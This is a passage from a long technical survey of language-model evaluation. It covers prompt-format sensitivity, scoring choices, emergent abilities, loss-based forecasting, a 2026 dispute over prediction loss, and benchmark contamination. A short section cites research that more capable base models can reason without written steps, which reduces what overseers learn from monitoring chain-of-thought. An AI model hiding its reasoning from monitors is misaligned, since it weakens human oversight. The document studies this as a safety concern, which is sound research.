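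The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6. This measure is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Of the 15 pairs that six models form, the setups agreed on three and disagreed on twelve. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first in setup A and last in setup B, while two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top, so a developer using one setup would have chosen data that a developer using the other would have rejected.

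Qian and colleagues can't say which ranking is right, because nobody knows the true order. Instead they judge a setup by three properties that a useful one should have:

- **Monotonicity:** scores should rise as a model trains on more text. They compute the rank correlation between the number of training tokens and the score, and average it over the models.
- **Non-randomness:** the best model should be clearly better than chance. They divide its lead over chance by the typical standard deviation of a model's scores over its last five checkpoints. A lead of 9 points with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would give 6.
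- **Ranking consistency:** the order of the models should not keep changing. They compute Kendall's tau between the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out the early part of training.

To judge a single choice, they took pairs of setups that differed in nothing else and counted how often each option did better, averaged over the three properties. They repeated this for three larger models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These are the win rates, in per cent:

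| Option | 2-billion-weight models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze formulation | 76 | 61 |
| Multiple-choice formulation | 20 | 38 |

Neither setup A's ranking nor setup B's is very reliable, because one setup uses accuracy and the other uses letters, and both options did very badly at this size. For small models, Qian and colleagues recommend using the cloze formulation, measuring the probability of the correct answer with a per-character correction, including five solved examples, and testing with more than one prompt.

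The advice changes with size because the weaknesses of accuracy and letters matter less for a stronger model. Accuracy seldom changes while a model is close to chance, but a larger model is starting to answer many questions correctly. It is also more likely to have learned to use the letters. Qian and colleagues call the differences between sizes only suggestive because they come from three models with different training data.

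The cloze formulation still won more often for the larger models, even though Lee and colleagues got much higher scores with letters on most knowledge tests. These results are compatible because a setup can give lower scores and still track a model's progress more steadily. A test can also have all three properties and measure the wrong thing. For example, a model's ability to imitate the style of a test might rise steadily and produce a consistent ranking of models.

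Some setups do well on these properties for purely mechanical reasons. The best of several prompts' scores is always at least as high as their mean, even when the model is guessing. Qian and colleagues compared this best score with the chance level for a single prompt, and it did better than the mean on non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. At the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, the best prompt's accuracy was already 3 points above the mean.

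### Punctuation and the order of the options

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared prompts that differed only in ways no reader would care about. One might begin "Passage:" and another "PASSAGE -", or the options might have Roman numerals instead of letters. They tried ten random formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the solved examples the same. The models were several sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Falcon, and GPT-3.5.

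The median difference between the best and the worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest, with Llama 2 13B, was 76 points. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't eliminate these differences. Chance probably explains some of the typical difference. With 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the best and worst of ten independent scores would differ by about 5 points even if all the formats were equally good. Using the same questions for every format makes this effect smaller, and chance can't explain differences of 70 points.

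Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues compared two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights. When one model scored at least 2 points higher with one format, there was a 14% probability that the other would score at least 2 points higher with a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher using either format could have published a firm conclusion. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores over a sample of plausible formats.

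The order of the options can also affect the score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and chooses A for the rest. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it scores 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%. It would score 40% if every correct answer were D, and 100% if every correct answer were A. Testing each question four times, with the correct answer once in each position, would give 55% whatever the original order. Gu and colleagues decided that this wasn't worth the extra computation. The correct answers in their tests are spread roughly evenly over the letters, and a model that strongly prefers one letter would usually do better with the cloze formulation, in which case OLMES would use the cloze score.

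Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the scoring method causes much of this sensitivity. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model instead wrote its answer and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. They also ranked four open models under each wording. The average correlation between these rankings was 0.30 with log-likelihoods and 0.92 with the judge.

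This is probably because a chat model often begins with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position are a poor guide to which option it would choose. Rewording the prompt can change how the reply begins without changing the answer. Automatic scoring doesn't have to be rigid, though. For competition mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

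All seven models were post-trained, so the result may not carry over to base models. A base model's written reply can drift into a new question or never answer at all, which leaves the judge with nothing to mark. Wording can also affect individual questions even when the average stays steady. When people marked the answers to a sample of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether the answer was right for 48% of the questions.

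### What else the test requires

Developmental psychologists have a similar problem when they test children. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

One can test a language model's grammar by giving it "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is", or by quoting the phrase and asking which word is most likely to come next. The second method adds a task demand, because the model must also understand the question and apply its knowledge to a quoted phrase. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) found that comparing probabilities directly generally did as well as asking or better. The less a question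 resembled ordinary text prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurement. A model that fails when asked about grammar may therefore still have learned the rule.

Most of the models in that study were post-trained. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used only base models, 13 of them with 1 to 70 billion weights, and asked whether task demands hurt the weaker ones more. They made four comparisons between a demanding test and a simpler one:

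| Ability | Simpler test | More demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word (LAMBADA) | Probability of the word after the passage | Probability of the word after a question about the passage |
| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more correct |
| Patterns of digits | Choose among given answers | Write the answer |
| Trick questions | Choose between the right answer and the tempting one | Write the answer |

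The gap between the simpler and the more demanding test tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size was statistically significant for everything except the trick questions. The gap mostly did not shrink with size in the Pythia models, which had trained on far less text than most of the others. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B. Its direct predictions on LAMBADA quickly reached a high level and stayed there, while its answers to the question about the passage kept improving for much longer. During that time, the model was apparently learning to handle the question more than to predict the word.

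The comparisons between choosing and writing are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. A model without the relevant knowledge would also show a large gap, because it would choose correctly between two answers half of the time but almost never write the correct answer by luck. On the trick questions, the small models slightly preferred the right answer over the tempting one, but they preferred quite different answers over both. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, because guessing gives 50% on either test.

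If the gap does shrink with size, a demanding test exaggerates the difference between a small model and a large one, because some of the large model's lead on grammar questions comes from being better at answering questions. That skill matters to someone who wants a model to answer users' questions, but someone who wants to know what pre-training has taught the model about grammar should compare the sentences directly.

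### Signal and noise

Even with the form of the test fixed, scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measure whether the differences between models are large enough to stand out from these fluctuations:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, over models trained with similar amounts of compute

noise = standard deviation / mean score, over the last few checkpoints of one model

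The signal-to-noise ratio is the spread of scores across models divided by the variation between checkpoints of a single model, with both measured relative to the mean score. Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 40%, with a mean of 35%, and each model's score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The signal is 10/35, the noise is 1.5/35, and the ratio is about 6.7. A one-point difference between two of these models would mean very little, because another checkpoint could easily reverse it.

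Heineman and colleagues calculated the ratio for ARC-Challenge with models of about a billion weights. It was 6.6 when they measured accuracy and 44.8 when they measured the bits per byte of the correct answer. To see whether this mattered for decisions about training data, they used existing models from the DataDecide project, whose researchers had trained a model with 150 million weights and another with a billion on each of 25 collections of text. They checked whether the small models ranked each pair of collections in the same order as the larger ones. The order matched for 83.3% of the 300 pairs when they used accuracy and 95.0% when they used bits per byte, so the number of wrong decisions fell from 50 to 15.

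Their definition uses the same measure to rank the small and the larger models. The result therefore shows that bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a larger one, but not that it predicts the larger model's accuracy equally well. A better ratio also didn't always lead to better decisions. On PIQA the ratio doubled, but the share of correct decisions stayed at about 73%.

Adding questions doesn't necessarily improve a test. Heineman and colleagues ranked the 57 subjects of MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the top 16 together had a higher ratio than the whole test and led to slightly better decisions. In 20 of the subjects, at least 5% of the questions had known errors, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

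### Reporting a score

The sentence "Llama 3 8B scores 79.3% on ARC-Challenge" leaves out nearly everything someone would need to repeat the test or compare the result with another. A fuller version is "The Llama 3 8B base model correctly answered 79.3% of the 1,172 questions in the ARC-Challenge test set. It chose among lettered options after five fixed examples, with the prompt in the published OLMES code. The standard error is 1.2 points." The standard error comes from the usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), and covers only the choice of questions. Mistral 7B got 78.6% on the same test, and that difference of about eight questions is little evidence that it is the weaker model.

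If a test uses the cloze formulation, the report must name the correction for answer length or familiarity. If the model writes its answers, the report must give the decoding settings, the stop strings and how a program or judge decided which answers were correct. If the testers tried several prompts, readers need to know how many, and whether the score is the best, the mean or the only one they kept. The range of scores over several formats is even more useful, especially for comparing models. A developer choosing training data should also report how much the score changed over the last few checkpoints.

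Publishing the code and the model's output for each question lets others check the rest. They may still get a slightly different score. Gu and colleagues point out that a different graphics processor or batch size can change the rounding enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied answers.

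## Do abilities appear suddenly, and does prediction loss foretell them?

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The smaller versions could hardly do any three-digit addition, while the largest got about 80% right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases like this from several families of models. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

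One example is Word in Context, a test in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suspected that models which read only from left to right are badly suited to such comparisons. Google's PaLM also reads from left to right, but it was larger and had far more training, and it beat chance. If many abilities behave like this, a developer can't tell from small models what the next large one will be able to do.

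### How a strict score creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p¹⁰:

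| Probability of getting a token right | Correct tokens out of ten, on average | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct tokens per answer and 11 points of exact match, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds half as many correct tokens but 49 points. The model at 0.5 would also look worse than it is, because it would most likely score zero on a test with 200 questions.

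Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they had to change to correct each answer, the improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. With more test questions, the small models' exact-match scores were low but above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two strict scores, exact match and one that gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also produced "emergence" in small image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

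The formula is too simple because each digit evidently becomes harder to get right as sums get longer. GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, which implies about 93% accuracy on each digit. At that rate it would have got 70% of five-digit additions right, but Brown and colleagues reported 9.3%. The added difficulty may come from the greater number of carries or from the irregular way GPT-3's tokenizer split long numbers.

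The jump is still real even if another score rises smoothly. A bookkeeper has little use for sums in which 95% of the digits are right, so for that purpose the ability does arrive late and fast. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that someone measuring the right quantity could often have predicted the jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on correct answers often kept falling in models whose accuracy was still at chance. But they had also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

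### Thresholds in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes the strongest case that some jumps remain when tasks are scored differently. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 0.3 to 32 billion weights on the same text with the same tokenizer, and compared task scores with pre-training loss instead of model size. When their losses were equal, a small model with long training did about as well as a large model with short training.

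On some tests, such as trivia, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On others, including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), scores stayed near the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. For the multiple-choice exams, Du and colleagues also tried two measures that can show gradual progress: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and a perfect answer (1 on the correct option and 0 on the rest). The threshold remained with both measures. The researchers proposed calling an ability emergent if models above a certain loss lack it and models below that loss have it.

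The multiple-choice results may have another explanation. In the training run that Gu and colleagues followed, the model scored above chance with the cloze formulation well before it could answer with letters. The threshold on MMLU may therefore reflect when the models learned to use lettered options more than when they learned law or chemistry. Measuring the probability of the correct letter wouldn't reveal this, because a model that can't use letters spreads its probability over them with almost no regard to which is correct. GSM8K has no lettered options, but its answers require several steps in a row, so the earlier ten-token arithmetic applies to it too.

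Some changes inside networks are abrupt, such as the formation of induction heads, which leaves a small bump in the loss curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests how this can fit with a loss that otherwise falls smoothly. In this theory, a model learns many separate skills, roughly in order of how often they help with prediction. Each skill may arrive suddenly, but the average over thousands of them is smooth. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across a family of models of increasing size. It dropped abruptly for some tokens and fell gradually for others, as it would if several skills contributed to predicting them.

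A model can gain a skill with almost no change in its average loss. As a rough example, suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of that token from 1/64 to nearly 1. The loss on that token falls by about 4.2, which lowers the average loss by only about 0.0004. Nobody would notice that change in a loss reported to three decimal places.

### Forecasting a score

Developers can forecast the loss itself quite well. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula of this kind to several hundred training runs:

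loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from small models. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some words, such as the name a novelist gives a minor character, cannot be predicted with certainty.

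Getting from the loss to a test score takes another step, and this is where emergence causes trouble. A common approach is to measure the model's loss ℓ on the correct answers and fit an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = chance + (1 − chance) / (1 + e^(k(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ₀ is the loss at which the model is halfway between chance and a perfect score, and k sets how steep the curve is. Take a four-option test with k = 10. A model with a loss of 1.5 should score 25.5% if ℓ₀ is 1.0 and 25.1% if ℓ₀ is 0.8, a difference too small for any test of ordinary size to detect. At a loss of 0.9, however, it should score 80% if ℓ₀ is 1.0 and 45% if ℓ₀ is 0.8. A developer can't tell which curve applies while all their models score no better than guessing, but has a reasonable chance of doing so once the best one starts to improve.

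Once models' scores on a test have started to rise, forecasts of larger models' scores can be accurate. Bhagia and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained a series of small models with about 1% of the compute of two larger ones, which had 7 and 13 billion weights. They used the small models to predict the larger models' accuracy on four multiple-choice tests to within 2 points. The error was larger on tests whose scores fluctuated more between checkpoints.

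OpenAI similarly forecast GPT-4's success at writing programs, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It forecast the average logarithm of the success rate. If success requires many steps to go right, the success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. Its logarithm is a sum, which changes more gradually.

Such successes may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on a wide range of tests and found that scores followed a predictable trend on only 39% of them. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, fell or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could also alter the trend.

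Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose more training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.002 to 0.02. A forecast of the loss on correct answers would capture this improvement. But if the same training raises the probability of the most likely wrong answer from 0.001 to 0.03, the model goes from right to wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss on correct answers doesn't measure.

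### OpenAI's losses and the next threshold

In November 2026, what prediction loss can foretell became a matter of public dispute when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most methods of building AI systems as ways to harness an intelligence that comes from the one simple process of training a predictor on a very large body of text. On this view, new and surprising abilities emerge mainly when prediction improves.

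Pachocki backed this up with losses that OpenAI measured on part of its own codebase. The text used for such a measurement must be absent from the training data, or the loss will partly reflect memorisation. Notes titled *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff as saying that the internal codebase is still their best held-out text, since they know it has never been public. The table's approximate figures for the two oldest models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the later ones come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet.

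| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

These small differences compound over a long text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.15 per token, which makes the exact text of a typical 100-token function about three million times more probable (e¹⁴·⁹). As with the ten-token answer, this arithmetic explains how a slow decline in average loss could accompany a sudden ability to write long programs or proofs, but it doesn't show that the decline caused the ability. Much of the gain could come from predicting layout and variable names, and the exact text is only one of many ways to write a correct function.

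According to overfeed.news, Pachocki said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but admits not knowing what they will be.

Developers may soon reach losses of 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, it would need about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

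This forecast is much weaker than a predicted score on a named test. It gives a loss but no ability to check for, so almost any impressive result at 0.69 would seem to confirm it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The model with a loss of 0.76 could do mathematics that the model at 0.91 couldn't, but OpenAI learned this only after building and testing it. Its reinforcement learning also differed from that of its predecessors, so we can't attribute the improvement to lower loss alone.

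The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, worries that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it had only a small amount of held-out text.

### Equal losses and unequal models

If new abilities came mainly from lower loss, models with equal losses should be about equally able. Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December with figures from both companies showing that they are not. To measure ability, Kaplan used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives these values:

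| Model | Loss on the developer's own text | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

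However, these comparisons use models that have already been through post-training. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o and o1 may also share a base model, which would explain why their losses agree to three decimals. If so, the 15.5-point gap measures what later training added and doesn't show how well loss predicts a base model's ability.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer pair for that question, since OpenAI trained neither of them to reason at length. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower and its index is 10 points higher, as Pachocki would expect. One pair isn't enough to settle the matter, but Kaplan's table is consistent with loss being a good guide among models with similar post-training. Kaplan objects to using loss alone to judge the final product.

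The newer Claude models follow the same pattern more loosely. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, lower than Opus 5.5's 0.243, but scored 175.8 on the index against Opus's 177.4. This 1.6-point difference may be noise, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the public version of the index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. When models differ more, lower loss does go with a higher score. Anthropic's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.225 and an index score of 186.3, both the best in the series.

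Their timing fits less well. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came around when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's base models hardly improved in that period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they are almost three years apart, and he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to post-training.

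In 2026, by contrast, the loss began to fall several times faster, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. Some of this mismatch may come from the scales of the two measures. Nobody knows how many index points a 0.1 drop in loss should correspond to, or whether that number should be the same at a loss of 0.9 as at 0.75.

A model can also have a high loss without being less able. Developers normally reduce the size of the weight adjustments towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan notes that they could alter this schedule and get a worse loss without a weaker model after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that can never produce the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, because it gives that text a probability of zero, yet it may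 be excellent at everything else. So Kaplan's lower bound makes a low loss evidence that a model has learned a great deal, but a high loss on one text is weaker evidence that it hasn't.

### Why losses from different developers don't compare

The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in Kaplan's table, 0.279 and 0.904, can't be compared because each company used its own tokenizer and its own test text. They therefore don't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts text three times as well as GPT-4o. As Faisal reports, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

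Converting to bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer, as long as the developer publishes the number of tokens and bytes in the test text. Tokenizers can differ even between one company's models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve doesn't correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement, but the uncorrected figures would show almost none.

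Differences in the test text are a harder problem, and no conversion can correct for them. Program code is full of brackets, repeated names and fixed phrases, so a model has a much lower loss on it than on a novel. Another sample of code would also have a different unpredictable remainder, the E of the scaling formula. A loss of 0.70 is therefore meaningful only for one sample of OpenAI's code, and another company couldn't tell whether its model had reached that loss without access to the sample. If OpenAI shared the sample, it could end up in somebody's training data and no longer work as a test.

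Two models can rank in opposite orders on different test texts. If one model scores 0.50 bits per byte on code and 0.70 on news, and another scores 0.60 on both, the first predicts code better and the second predicts news better. Because a low loss on one kind of text may not carry over to others, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that separately measures how well a model predicts each of 546 kinds of English text and code, including individual Reddit forums and programming languages.

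Ord also objects that if OpenAI has put more code into its recent training data, its models' loss on code will have fallen faster than the models have improved in general. Ivanov, of the research group Aether, tested a set of open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear. But the correlation was less consistent for single datasets, and OpenAI's curve was measured on text from a single codebase.

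### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's pairs show that ability can rise while the loss stays the same, but a few hand-picked pairs don't show how fast it usually rises. Ivanov estimated this for open-weight reasoning models, using 19 of them that had a known base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Ivanov corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers and fitted a simple formula:

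index = a − b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the finished model)

The constant c, the yearly gain for models whose base models have the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35 to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the index. The estimate hardly changed when Ivanov used a different mixture of text to measure the loss.

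On this estimate, roughly half of recent progress in open models came from better prediction and half from everything else. If so, Pachocki and Kaplan are each describing one half. Release date is a proxy for all the other causes, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and any growing tendency to train for the benchmarks in the index. Newer models tend to have lower losses, so with 19 models over 18 months it is hard to separate the effect of release date from that of loss. The wide interval reflects some of this uncertainty.

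As Ivanov says, the estimate may not hold for the strongest closed models. The Claude models in Kaplan's table gained 10.5 points at equal loss between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 16 points a year, more than double Ivanov's figure. Those eight months included Anthropic's first model with extended reasoning. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-time gain from learning to reason at length.

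The rate would also probably change if developers agreed to a limit on lowering the loss. They would put more effort into post-training, and ability at a fixed loss might rise faster than before. Ivanov's conclusion that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress depends on the rate not increasing in this way.

### Reasoning without writing it down

Loss is more closely tied to what a model can do without written reasoning. To complete "347 + 586 =" directly, a model must work out the carries using only the layers of its network before it produces the first digit of 933. A model that writes out its working can first add the units, then the tens, and read its own intermediate results.

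Ordinary text mostly gives results without the intermediate steps, so a model that can compute more in its layers will predict it better. The loss measures this directly, because the model can't write out reasoning between one word of the test text and the next. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki remarked that writing out reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. This helps to explain Kaplan's pairs, since much of o1 and o3's advantage over GPT-4o comes from written reasoning, which the loss doesn't measure.

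Two recent works support the connection. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that lower perplexity in the base model leads to better reasoning without written steps, as do some changes in network design. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from other sources and found a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the fine-tuned model can do without writing down its reasoning. Both worry about safety, because people who monitor an AI system by reading its reasoning will learn less if the system can solve hard problems without writing any.

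The result suggests that researchers could better test what loss predicts by comparing it with scores on problems that models must answer immediately, without written reasoning. Benchmarks that allow long reasoning mix the base model's ability with the skill of using written steps, which comes largely from later training. The comparison should produce fewer exceptions like GPT-4.5 and o3, though the relation still wouldn't be exact. draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs its activations through the same layers several times. This design gives a model more steps of computation per token, so it can improve unwritten reasoning by more than the change in loss would suggest.

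### Coverage of good answers

Even for a single base model and a single test, the average loss doesn't show how the loss is distributed over the problems. Suppose two models face ten problems, each with exactly one good answer. The first model gives every good answer a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The second gives nine of the good answers a probability of nearly 1 and the tenth a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. Both models have an average loss of 5 per answer.

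| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 5 | 5 |
| Problems solved with one attempt | 0.7% | 90% |
| With 100 attempts | 49% | 90% |
| With 1,000 attempts | 99.9% | 90% |

The second model is better for someone who wants an answer on the first attempt. If they can try a thousand times and check the results, the first model is better, because the second model will almost never solve the tenth problem.

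Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, built a theory around this difference. They look at answers drawn from the training distribution and ask how often the model gives an answer less than 1/N of the probability it has there:

coverage failure at N = P[ p_data(answer) / p_model(answer) ≥ N ]

N corresponds roughly to the number of answers one can sample. If an answer is common in good text and at most 100 times rarer in the model's output, a few hundred samples will probably include it. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods that draw many answers and keep the best one to succeed. Reinforcement learning similarly depends on coverage, because it can reward only answers that the model sometimes produces.

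They also prove that next-token training improves coverage even though coverage isn't its explicit target, and that coverage can become good while the loss still looks poor. The excess loss of a whole answer, the part above what a perfect predictor would have, adds up over its tokens, so a model that is slightly off at every token of a long proof has a large total excess. Coverage depends on how many answers fall below the cutoff, not on how far below they fall. In the example, the second model's entire loss comes from one answer. Raising that answer's probability from e⁻⁵⁰ to e⁻³⁰ would lower the model's average loss from 5 to 3, but the problem would still be unsolvable in practice.

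The theory gives a reason to expect both things that Pachocki and Kaplan observed. Lower loss usually brings better coverage, which gives later training more good answers to build on, but two models with equal loss can differ in which good answers they are likely enough to produce. The theory assumes that good answers occur in the training data with some definite probability, but nobody knows those probabilities for real web text. The nearest practical measure is pass@k with a large k, on problems whose answers a program can check. This requires many samples when correct answers are rare. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a correct solution on each attempt, 10,000 samples have only a 63% chance of including one.

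## Does a correct completion show that the model has the ability?

A correct completion is good evidence of an ability only if a model without the ability would probably get it wrong. Suppose a model that can add completes "347 + 586 =" correctly 95% of the time, and a model that can't add does so 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one correct answer makes the odds that the model can add 95 times as high. If the test instead asks whether the sum is 933, yes or no, a model that can't add is right half the time, and a correct answer makes the odds only 1.9 times as high.

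A model can succeed without the ability, most simply by guessing. It may also have seen the question in training, or it may find a clue in the answer options.

### Reciting the test

Popular test questions appear all over the web, so they easily end up in training data. This is called contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first part of maths problems and letting them write the rest. One problem in MATH-500 asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

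These are the percentages of problems that two base models completed exactly after seeing the first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 (30 competition problems) | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5. AIME is the same competition every year, so a change in style is unlikely to explain the drop from 20% to 0%, although 20% is only six problems.

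This is also a completion test, with a prompt, greedy decoding and exact-match scoring. But a model can't use mathematical skill to work out how somebody else's question ends. If a model's most likely token were right 70% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a 30-token ending about once in 44,000 attempts. Short or formulaic endings are easier to reproduce, which is probably why both models completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems when given the first 80% of each one.

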